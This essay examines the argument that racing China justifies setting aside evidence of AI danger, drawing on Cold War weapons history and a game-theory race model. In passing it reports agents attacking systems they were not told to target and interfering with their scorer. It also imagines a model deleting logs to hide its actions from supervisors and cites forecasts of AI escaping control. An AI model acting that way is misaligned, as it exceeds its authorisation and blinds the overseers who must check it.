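# The Race with China as a Reason to Set Aside Evidence of AI Danger

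## What the race argument says

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. The next day a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

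Trump's answer is a short form of the race argument, the claim that a country must not slow or restrict AI because a rival, usually China, would then get ahead. United States officials have often answered warnings about advanced AI this way since 2025. Most of the warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

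Some of the evidence about these models comes from a small office in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up as the U.S. AI Safety Institute to test new models with the voluntary cooperation of the companies that build them. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with a budget of $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Its British counterpart's budget is about eight times as large.

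### The premises

Written out in full, the race argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A rival is racing to build the most capable AI, and will carry on whatever the United States does.
2. The American lead over that rival is small.
3. Safety measures cost speed.
4. Losing the race would be worse than the danger that the safety measures would reduce.

Therefore the United States must not slow or restrict its AI development.

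The race argument assumes that China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does. If China would slow down when the United States did, a slowdown would not change their relative positions. Senior Chinese figures have given this assumption some support. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But while Gao rejected a general slowdown, he also said that regulators should restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Some critics doubt that China is running the race that Americans describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story may rest on misconceptions about what China wants from AI, and that it serves companies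 that seek government contracts and looser rules.

Trump does not always describe the lead as small. In January 2026 he said that the United States led "by a tremendous amount", while the experts consulted for *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) put the lead at a few months. A country that is far ahead can slow down for a while and stay ahead. Amodei's own proposal relies on this, and he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and concludes that the lead people require depends more on perceived threats than on benchmarks. If she is right, evidence of a longer lead would not change the race argument's conclusion, because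 no one has said how long a lead would be enough.

One premise of the race argument is that safety measures slow AI development. Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI in May 2026 because he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", as he says in PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*. But some measures slow development more than others. A cap on the computing power that companies may use for training slows it directly. A rule that holds finished models back for longer testing lets development continue inside the company. It may also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models after release, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives an example. If this learning is worth about six months of progress to Chinese companies,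 and American companies hold each model for six more months, Chinese companies lose about six months of access to new models, and the balance may hardly change. So a person can accept every other premise of the race argument and still favor some safety measures over others.

The argument depends most on the premise that losing is worse. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the country with the better systems would improve faster, and a small lead would grow. That country could then develop weapons and defenses that no one else can match, disarm its opponents with little harm to itself, and keep them disarmed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, contrasts the AI race with the Cold War in *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026). If the Soviet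 Union had pulled ahead in missiles, he argues, the United States could have built more, but a country that fell behind in self-improving AI might never catch up. Some supporters of regulation also want to stay ahead, including Anthropic, which has campaigned for AI regulation and holds that democracies must lead in developing the technology.

The dominance doctrine assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it, though its defenders seldom say so. The view that Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine agrees about the speed of progress but denies that the builder will have control. If it is right, winning the race gains nothing, because a system that escapes its makers defeats them along with everybody else. Evidence that developers are losing control of their models is therefore a reason to think both that the danger is greater and that winning is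 worth less.

The race argument still deserves to be taken seriously. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei himself called the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". In the same answer, he expected both countries to keep developing AI "absent very strong evidence of danger". On that version of the argument, the conclusion holds only until strong enough evidence arrives, so much depends on how officials treat the evidence.

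### Danger evidence and five ways to treat it

Evidence of AI danger means test results, incidents, research findings or expert assessments indicating that an AI system or its successors could cause serious harm.

In an evaluation, examiners give a model a task, such as breaking into a computer network built for the test, and record how often it succeeds. Other examiners can repeat a good evaluation, but a model may do more or less outside test conditions.

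Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked systems that no one had told them to target, in a case involving the company Hugging Face, and tried to interfere with the system that was scoring them. The incident shows that agents can behave this way, but it is weaker evidence of how often they will.

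Expert reports predict furthest ahead and are the easiest evidence to dispute. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months AI might coordinate swarms of agents able to take over the internet. This is a forecast, and although Amodei knows the technology well, he also has a financial interest in selling it.

An official who makes the race argument can treat evidence of AI danger in five ways. Suppose a government laboratory reports that a new model, in a simulated attack, broke into a hospital's network and then deleted the logs that would have shown its supervisors what it had done.

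| Treatment | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Outweighing | Accepting danger evidence but judging that losing the race would be worse | "The finding is correct, and we will allow the release, because China would overtake us if we waited." |
| Denying | Rejecting danger evidence as false or exaggerated | "Software does not cover its tracks. This did not happen." |
| Narrowing | Counting only some dangers and leaving out the rest | The ministry orders better defenses for hospitals and leaves the deleted logs out of its summary. |
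| Discrediting | Dismissing danger evidence because of who presents it | "The woman who runs that laboratory used to work for a safety charity." |
| Withholding | Collecting danger evidence but keeping it from the public | The minister reads the report and locks it in a safe. |

Of these ways to set evidence aside, only outweighing leaves it intact. An official who argues that the race with China outweighs a finding still counts the whole finding, so a worse finding next year would count for more, and critics can dispute the weights. An official who denies the finding or discredits its source doesn't count it at all, and one who narrows it counts only part of it. Withholding the finding may leave the minister fully informed, but it keeps the evidence from legislators, voters and other scientists, who then cannot check whether the minister weighed it properly.

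Officials are sometimes right to reject evidence of danger, because tests go wrong and forecasters exaggerate. It is also fair to ask what a witness stands to gain, though a motive is a better reason to doubt a forecast than a test that someone else can repeat. To reject a finding soundly, an official needs a reason that bears on the finding itself. Competition with China is not such a reason, because it does not change the result of the hospital test.

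Officials often mix the treatments. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Trump used denial, calling the companies' concerns "a hoax", while his former AI adviser David Sacks used discrediting, saying that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt by an established company to win rules that hold back newer rivals. By November, according to AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*, Trump was saying that AI had "some bad elements" while rejecting any "globalist regulation". That is closer to outweighing, although he did not say which dangers he had weighed.

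Withholding of evidence is harder to attribute to the race argument. ABC News reported that the government's testing center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. ABC's story gave no official explanation, so it is unclear whether the race argument played a part.

### A worked example

Outweighing sounds reasonable, and it can be. Some invented numbers show what it commits an official to.

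Suppose that if the United States races ahead, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and the chance that the rival gets ahead is 20%. If it slows down, the chance of catastrophe falls to 6% and the chance that the rival gets ahead rises to 35%. Write C for how bad a catastrophe would be and L for how bad losing the race would be. The expected harm is then:

- racing: 0.10 × C + 0.20 × L
- slowing: 0.06 × C + 0.35 × L

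Slowing down lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of losing the race by 15. It is the better choice if a catastrophe is more than 3.75 times as bad as losing (0.15 / 0.04), so an official who thinks a catastrophe is three times as bad should race.

Now suppose new evidence of danger puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% with racing and 12% with slowing. Slowing then reduces the chance by 8 percentage points, so the threshold falls to 15 ÷ 8, or 1.875. The official who thinks a catastrophe is three times as bad as losing should now slow down, even though her values and her view of China have not changed.

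Evidence does not have to change every decision. An official who thinks a catastrophe is only 1.5 times as bad as losing should race in both cases, but he can say what would change his mind. He should slow down if doing so would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. In the example, slowing down always cuts that chance by two-fifths, so he should slow down once the chance of catastrophe with racing passes 25%.

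To justify racing even if catastrophe were certain, an official would have to believe that losing the race is more than 2.67 times as bad as the catastrophe. Few people would defend that belief when the catastrophe could kill most of humanity, including the rival. An official who doesn't believe this but would race regardless of the probability of catastrophe has discounted the evidence, even if he says he accepts it.

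A danger can grow without strengthening the case for a slowdown, because the case depends on how much danger the slowdown would remove. If the new evidence had made the chances 20% and 16%, slowing would still remove only 4 points and the threshold would stay at 3.75. The case also depends on how much slowing would help the rival. If it raised the rival's chance of getting ahead by 5 points instead of 15, the first threshold would be 1.25.

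So far the example has left out the chance that the rival's own system causes the catastrophe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that restraint can be harmful on balance, for safety as well as for other goals, for example by unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes. Suppose that a rival that gets ahead has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Slowing makes it 15 points likelier that the rival gets ahead, so it adds 1.5 points of catastrophe risk from abroad. The net reduction in risk shrinks from 4 points to 2.5, and the threshold rises from 3.75 to 6. If the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe were above about 27%, slowing would increase the total danger.

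This is a serious point in favor of racing, but the evidence still matters. A finding about how advanced AI behaves is likely to apply to Chinese systems too. If it doubles the danger on both sides, slowing removes 8 points at home and adds 3 from abroad, and the threshold falls from 6 to 3, halving as it did before.

The example also ignores the benefits that a slowdown would delay, and it treats the odds as fixed once a country has chosen its speed. Amodei disputes the second assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. A country could, for instance, keep its speed and spend more on safeguards, which would change the 10%.

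### Securitization

How much weight officials give to losing the race depends partly on how they talk about it. Scholars of international relations use the word securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. A politician who succeeds at this can act in secret, get emergency spending or bypass ordinary debate, because people who fear for their survival ask fewer questions about procedure. The term applies whether or not the threat is real.

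Talk about AI and China often takes this form. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, granted that AI needed some safety measures and added that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). In the worked example, such language makes L larger. If losing comes to seem as bad as a catastrophe, slowing is worth choosing only if it reduces the danger by more than 15 points, and evidence of danger that would once have justified slowing no longer does.

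People who warn about AI can use the same kind of language, presenting AI as the threat and all of humanity as what needs protection. Scholars call this macrosecuritization. Both claims may be sincere and partly true, but they support opposite exceptional measures. A government that fears China above all wants its companies to speed up, while one that fears AI wants them to slow down.

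## Earlier rivalries and danger evidence, 1945–1992

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told its members they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority with control over every dangerous use of atomic energy. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and the United States kept building bombs. In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

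Over the following decades, officials on both sides of the Cold War received evidence that their weapons programs endangered their own people. Many of the files are now open, which makes it possible to compare what officials knew with what they said and helps to show how much of the difference came from the rivalry.

### Who declares a threat, and to whom

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a securitizing actor, usually a political leader, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing that needs protection, which is most often the state. The declaration succeeds if an audience accepts it, and only then can the actor take exceptional measures.

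*'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research that followed the book, cites George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had a usable stock of weapons of mass destruction. Investigators later found none. The theory implies that the size of a danger does not determine whether a government will treat it as a matter of survival.

Actors who need an audience's agreement have a reason to overstate their case. According to E-International Relations' student introduction *Securitisation Theory*, they often exaggerate a threat's urgency and describe a point of no return after which nothing else will matter.

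The audience is the least developed part of securitization theory. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require only that a claim of threat resonate enough to make emergency measures legitimate, and critics complain that nobody has said how to tell when this has happened. One researcher proposes looking for a change of policy, but if that change is the only evidence of securitization, securitization cannot also explain it. To avoid this circularity, a historian has to find out what officials said and asked before they decided.

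A leader may also have several audiences. *‘Securitization’ revisited* describes how Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, the approval he formally needed. In a secret weapons program, the only audience whose approval matters may be a few officials with security clearances. The scientists who know most about the danger may advise those officials, but they have no vote.

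### Sears on why fear of the rival wins

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, extended the theory to larger-scale threats. The original work had concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because such groups easily see one another as threats. Someone who speaks for all of humanity has a harder time finding an audience.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied this difficulty in his doctoral dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023). He asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers that could end civilization, a pattern he called macrosecuritization failure. He argued that because no world authority can declare such a threat and act on it, the great powers have to do so together. They can do this when they share a story in which humanity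 is in danger. When each tells a story in which its own nation is in danger from the others, they fear their rivals more than the weapon.

Sears names three conditions that affect which story prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much the domestic groups behind each story influence the state, and what leaders believe about the threat. He traces these conditions through the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and artificial intelligence since 2014.

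The failure of Baruch's plan fits the theory well. The Americans had a monopoly that everyone expected to end, so the distribution of power was about to shift. Scientists from the wartime bomb project campaigned for world government but had little power over the state. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025) follows their campaign from the end of the war to the first Soviet test in 1949. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb.

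The plan also illustrates an objection to speaking in humanity's name, which is that a powerful state can present its own interests as those of humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023) give this warning in *Existential security*, a critique of an earlier article by Sears. Under Baruch's terms, the United States would have kept its bombs until the system of control was working, and Soviet diplomats saw this as a way to make the American monopoly permanent. Hobson and Corry also doubt that the habits of national security, which divide people into us and them, can simply be extended to the whole planet. If they are right, rivalry may not be the only obstacle to great-power consensus, because the weaker side may also have good grounds to distrust the offer.

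Three cases can't separate the effects of three conditions, and what leaders believe about a threat is close to what Sears wants to explain. His theory is also about action, and a government can fully accept evidence without acting on it. The theory therefore predicts that other concerns can outweigh the evidence, but it does not by itself predict that officials will deny a finding, narrow it, discredit its source or withhold it. Those responses need a further cause, such as secrecy, and the cases below suggest what it was.

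### Why the bomb stayed

Rivalry may explain why states built nuclear weapons, but the weapons outlasted the Cold War. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears's work to explain why they did.

When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival or required extraordinary measures. Truman was half persuaded that it did, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and budgets depended on the weapons, and getting rid of them had become hard. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when its harms are least known and difficult to control once they are clear. Evidence can therefore come too late to matter even if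 nobody suppresses it.

The article's other point is about the kind of risk nuclear weapons create. People widely believe that the weapons make major war rarer but far worse when it happens. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 0.5% chance of failing in any year. A president who serves four years then faces a risk of about 2%, which may seem acceptable in exchange for peace, but over a century the risk is about 39%. Each government gets the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones. In surveys from the Cold War and since, many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, yet most did not call it one of their country's main problems. It seemed far off, and they felt they could do nothing about it.

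The article concludes that deterrence will eventually fail if states rely on it forever. That conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. If a risk of 0.5% a year halved every twenty years, the total would never exceed about 18%. Defenders of deterrence can therefore accept the reasoning and argue that better safeguards will keep lowering the risk. *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (2007) responds to those who defend deterrence while expecting war to continue. It argues that even if deterrence works as well as they believe, it benefits the living at the expense of later generations.

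Other scholars put more weight on the state itself. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear routines give states a stable sense of identity, which makes them reluctant to disarm. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that policy makers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global dangers, meaning they treat them as permanent. On these accounts, officials can live with evidence of danger even without an active rival.

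### The hydrogen bomb

The cases that follow can show how officials treated evidence of danger and what reasons they gave. They can't show how often governments suppress such evidence. Historians know about these cases because someone eventually opened a file, won access in a lawsuit or kept a tissue sample. Successful suppression is missing from the record, and historians seldom write about findings that officials accepted and quietly acted on. Tobacco companies also hid evidence about smoking with no foreign rival to point to, so the presence of a rival proves little about why evidence was suppressed.

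The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later, the scientists on the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built American nuclear bombs, met to consider whether to develop a hydrogen bomb at full speed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee. It estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It also pointed out that the design had no inherent limit on its explosive power, so using it would kill enormous numbers of civilians.

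All eight members present opposed a crash program. Six of them thought the United States should never build the weapon. They argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union did build the weapon, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed asking other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a test would probably be detectable from abroad.

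Truman met his advisers on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. According to the State Department official R. Gordon Arneson, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. Truman did not dispute what the committee had said about the weapon, but he treated the Soviet ability to build it as outweighing those concerns. The committee had not denied that ability, but had argued that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union built the bomb. Truman's question did not address that argument.

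The decision has good defenders. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, began work on it in 1948, before Truman made his decision. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's circle would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'". These arguments count heavily against the six who wanted to renounce the weapon whatever others did, but less against Fermi and Rabi, whose pledge did not require trust. Nobody proposed the pledge to Moscow, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. Three years later, the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb of the same type that was ready to drop from an aircraft.

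The government also withheld the committee's report until the 1970s, so voters could not weigh the advice that Truman had rejected. When the AEC's general manager drew up charges against Oppenheimer in December 1953, he included Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance the next year. It based that decision on his associations and truthfulness rather than his advice, but other scientists could see that the charges had included his opposition to the bomb.

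### Fallout

The danger of a hydrogen war was a forecast, but fallout, the radioactive dust from bomb tests, was already landing on people and animals. In the spring of 1953 the AEC exploded eleven devices in Nevada. Ranchers had wintered about 11,700 sheep near the test site and then walked them home to Utah. Some 4,400 of these ewes and lambs died. Veterinarians found burns on the animals and radioactive iodine in their thyroid glands. One veterinarian, Robert Thompsett, concluded that radiation had contributed to the deaths, but the AEC had him rewrite his report without that conclusion. In January 1954 the commission announced that its tests had not been responsible.

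The ranchers sued in Bulloch v. United States and lost in 1956, because Judge Sherman Christensen accepted the government's evidence about the cause. Congress opened the AEC's files in 1979. Harold Knapp, who had studied fallout for the AEC, recalculated the doses and found that radiation had probably caused the deaths. In 1982 Christensen decided that the government had deceived his court, and he ordered a new trial. An appeals court ruled that the conduct was not fraud and reversed him, so the ranchers never got one. After a quarter of a century of government denial and withholding, the evidence had come out too late to help them.

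The Castle Bravo test, on 1 March 1954 in the Marshall Islands, was too large to hide. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, and dropped fallout on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Ten days later the AEC announced that 236 islanders and 28 Americans had been exposed to some radiation but had no burns and were all well. Many of the islanders had already vomited, and burns soon appeared on their skin. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, told reporters that the fishermen's injuries probably came from chemicals in the coral dust. In private he suggested to the president's press secretary that the boat was a Soviet spy ship. One of the fishermen died that September. The AEC did not publish an account of how far the fallout had spread until February 1955.

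In the same month the commissioners discussed whether to go ahead with new tests in Nevada. According to the minutes, Thomas Murray said that they must not let anything interfere with the series, "nothing". No finding about fallout could change the decision of a government that reasons this way, so it is not comparing dangers.

The AEC also narrowed the evidence by concentrating its safety limits on radiation from outside the body. Iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, reaches people mainly through milk. Cows eat contaminated grass, and the iodine collects in the thyroid glands of children who drink their milk. Knapp calculated the iodine doses in the early 1960s, over the objections of colleagues, and found that some children near the test site had probably received very large ones. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between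 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer in the United States. The range is wide because nobody measured most of the doses while it was still possible.

President Bill Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994 to investigate what the government had done. Its 1995 final report compares public statements with internal documents across several programs. Federal health officials who measured radon in uranium mines from about 1950 knew that it endangered the miners but did not warn them. In Project Sunshine, a study of how much strontium-90 from fallout was entering human bones, the AEC collected infants' remains from around the world and gave doctors a cover story about the purpose. The committee found no evidence that the United States had deliberately exposed the Marshall Islanders to radiation, though many of them suspected it.

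The committee found that a 1947 AEC memorandum ordered officials to keep documents about experiments on humans secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The AEC had received the power to classify documents for national security, and officials then used it to protect the agency from embarrassment and legal claims. The rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore often had an indirect effect, by creating secrecy that officials could use for other purposes.

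Defenders of the AEC can fairly say that scientists in the 1950s honestly disagreed about small doses, and that the commissioners feared falling behind a hostile state that tested its own bombs with even less care. Those points would support telling the public that the tests carried some risk and that the country had to accept it. The AEC instead said that there was no danger, which it knew to be untrue in the worst cases.

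### Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

The Soviet Union had no free press or independent courts to uncover what officials concealed. On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released a small cloud of anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died over the following weeks. The government said they had eaten infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. When the United States accused the Soviet Union in 1980 of hiding an accident at a weapons plant, Soviet officials called the charge slander.

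The rivalry also affected how people outside the Soviet Union judged the evidence. Many skeptics saw an accusation from Washington as propaganda, and several American scientists found the Soviet story plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the 1980s. They included the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who later led the team that disproved it.

Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue from the autopsies. The damage was in the chest, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team interviewed families in 1992 and 1993 and plotted where each victim had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow band running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction. The team published the result in Science in 1994. President Boris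 Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, had admitted in 1992 that the military was to blame.

Denial, withholding and discrediting all occurred in this case, and the rivalry was a strong reason for all three. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have meant admitting that it had violated the treaty. It moved its anthrax production to Kazakhstan and continued it there.

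The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 fits the rivalry explanation less well. The reactor's designers knew it had two dangerous properties. At low power, steam forming in the cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The control rods, meant to stop the reaction, had graphite sections at their lower ends. When operators inserted the rods from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons, so the power there rose for a few seconds instead of falling. Engineers had seen this in tests at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, in 1983. The designers informed other organizations that ran such reactors and proposed changes, but nobody made them at Chernobyl. The men on shift in 1986 did not know that the emergency shutdown button could set off an accident.

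At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, the Soviet delegation mostly blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers accepted this at first, but their 1992 report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Soviet officials had withheld evidence of the design's dangers, even from the operators. Competition with the West may have contributed, because the ministry that developed these reactors also made nuclear weapons and was similarly secretive about both. But electricity targets and the reluctance of institutes to admit a mistake are enough to explain most of the withholding. Engineers altered the remaining reactors within a few years of the accident, so the repairs had always been possible.

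### The test ban and the end of American germ weapons

Cold War governments sometimes acted on evidence of danger. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

By then the agencies that ran the tests no longer controlled the evidence about fallout. Japanese chemists had analyzed the ash from the Lucky Dragon and published what it contained. In St. Louis, a citizens' committee founded by doctors and scientists asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The first results, published in Science in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in children born as testing increased. The chemist Linus Pauling had collected the signatures of thousands of scientists against testing. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee tried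 to discredit him by summoning him and demanding the names of those who had helped him. It failed, partly because the findings no longer depended on Pauling and others could test teeth themselves. When President John F. Kennedy asked the public to support the test ban treaty, he spoke of children with leukemia and refused to treat them as statistics.

The treaty also required little military sacrifice. Both countries could go on testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests in the three decades after it than in the two decades before. Each side could detect a violation from outside the other's territory. A ban on all tests failed over inspections, because Washington wanted about seven a year on Soviet soil and Nikita Khrushchev offered three at most. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in return for promises of continued underground testing and a readiness to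 resume tests in the air. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

It is hard to say how much of this the evidence achieved, because the missile crisis had also frightened both leaders, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Sears would be right to see a consensus among great powers, but their rivalry continued. The two sides agreed because they had found a measure that removed most of the fallout without changing the balance between them.

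Richard Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is stronger evidence that rivals can restrain themselves, because he did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The events behind it began in March 1968, when about 6,000 sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, after the Army sprayed nerve agent from an aircraft nearby. The Army at first denied responsibility, as the AEC had after sheep died in 1953, but within days a Utah senator released a Pentagon document confirming the test. Although the agent was a chemical weapon, the scandal led to congressional hearings on both chemical and biological weapons, and in May 1969 the White House ordered the first thorough review of both in more than a decade.

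On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited research to defense. He fully and publicly accepted the evidence of danger, saying that the weapons' consequences could be uncontrollable and that they might cause global epidemics. There were also strategic reasons to renounce them. Generals had never found much use for weapons that act slowly and can drift back over their own troops. Meselson, who advised the White House, argued that because germ weapons were cheap, developing them would teach poorer countries how to threaten the United States. The country also had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that it would use them if anyone attacked it with germs.

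The review also mattered because Nixon's staff collected the views of the State Department, the intelligence agencies and scientists from outside the program, instead of leaving the judgment to the people who made the weapons. Truman had also received outside advice in 1949, but in 1969 the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review, and few powerful people in Washington wanted to keep the weapons.

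The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. As defenders of the race argument would have predicted, the rival carried on whatever the United States did, and a treaty without inspections did not stop it. But the Soviet lead in germ weapons, which lasted about twenty years, brought Moscow no known military advantage. The American nuclear arsenal would have deterred a germ attack about as well after 1969 as before. Giving up a weapon that had no substitute would have been riskier.

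## How China entered the argument about AI, 2016–2024

Nixon could give up germ weapons because he kept nuclear ones, but people who fear losing a race to advanced AI believe that nothing would make up for the loss. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyzed how such a belief affects safety. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The paper does not mention China, and its competitors are teams, which could be companies or countries.

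### The race model

In the model, each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so a weak team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and only that team's safety level then matters. If it chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

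Giving up all safety adds at most 1 to a team's score. When µ is large, differences in capability far outweigh that gain, and teams have little reason to skimp on safety. When µ is close to zero, the team that skimps most wins, so every team abandons safety.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the ratio of L to C in the first section's worked example, so an official who thinks a catastrophe is three times as bad as losing has an enmity of one third. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

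The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know. For example, two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 2 might turn out to have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2.

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose total safety. Cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning, but it would add just as much risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The chance of disaster is zero.
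- If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that number. The stronger team wins with a safety of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one knows that its rival could score 1.2 by taking no precautions at all. It has to score 1.2 itself, which leaves it a safety of 0.3. The chance of disaster is 70%.

If the weaker team's capability had been 0.4, the stronger team would have led by more than 1 and could have kept total safety even with everything known. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster at µ = 2, averaged over every capability the teams might have.

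| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

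Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge made the race more dangerous. They suggest that teams might keep what they know secret when capability or enmity is high, but add that secrecy can hinder trust. This gives officials a respectable argument for withholding test results, since rivals who learn that a model can break into networks also learn how good it is. The argument is weaker for hiding a finding that a model disobeyed its instructions, because a rival would learn little from it about how to catch up.

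### What the model leaves out

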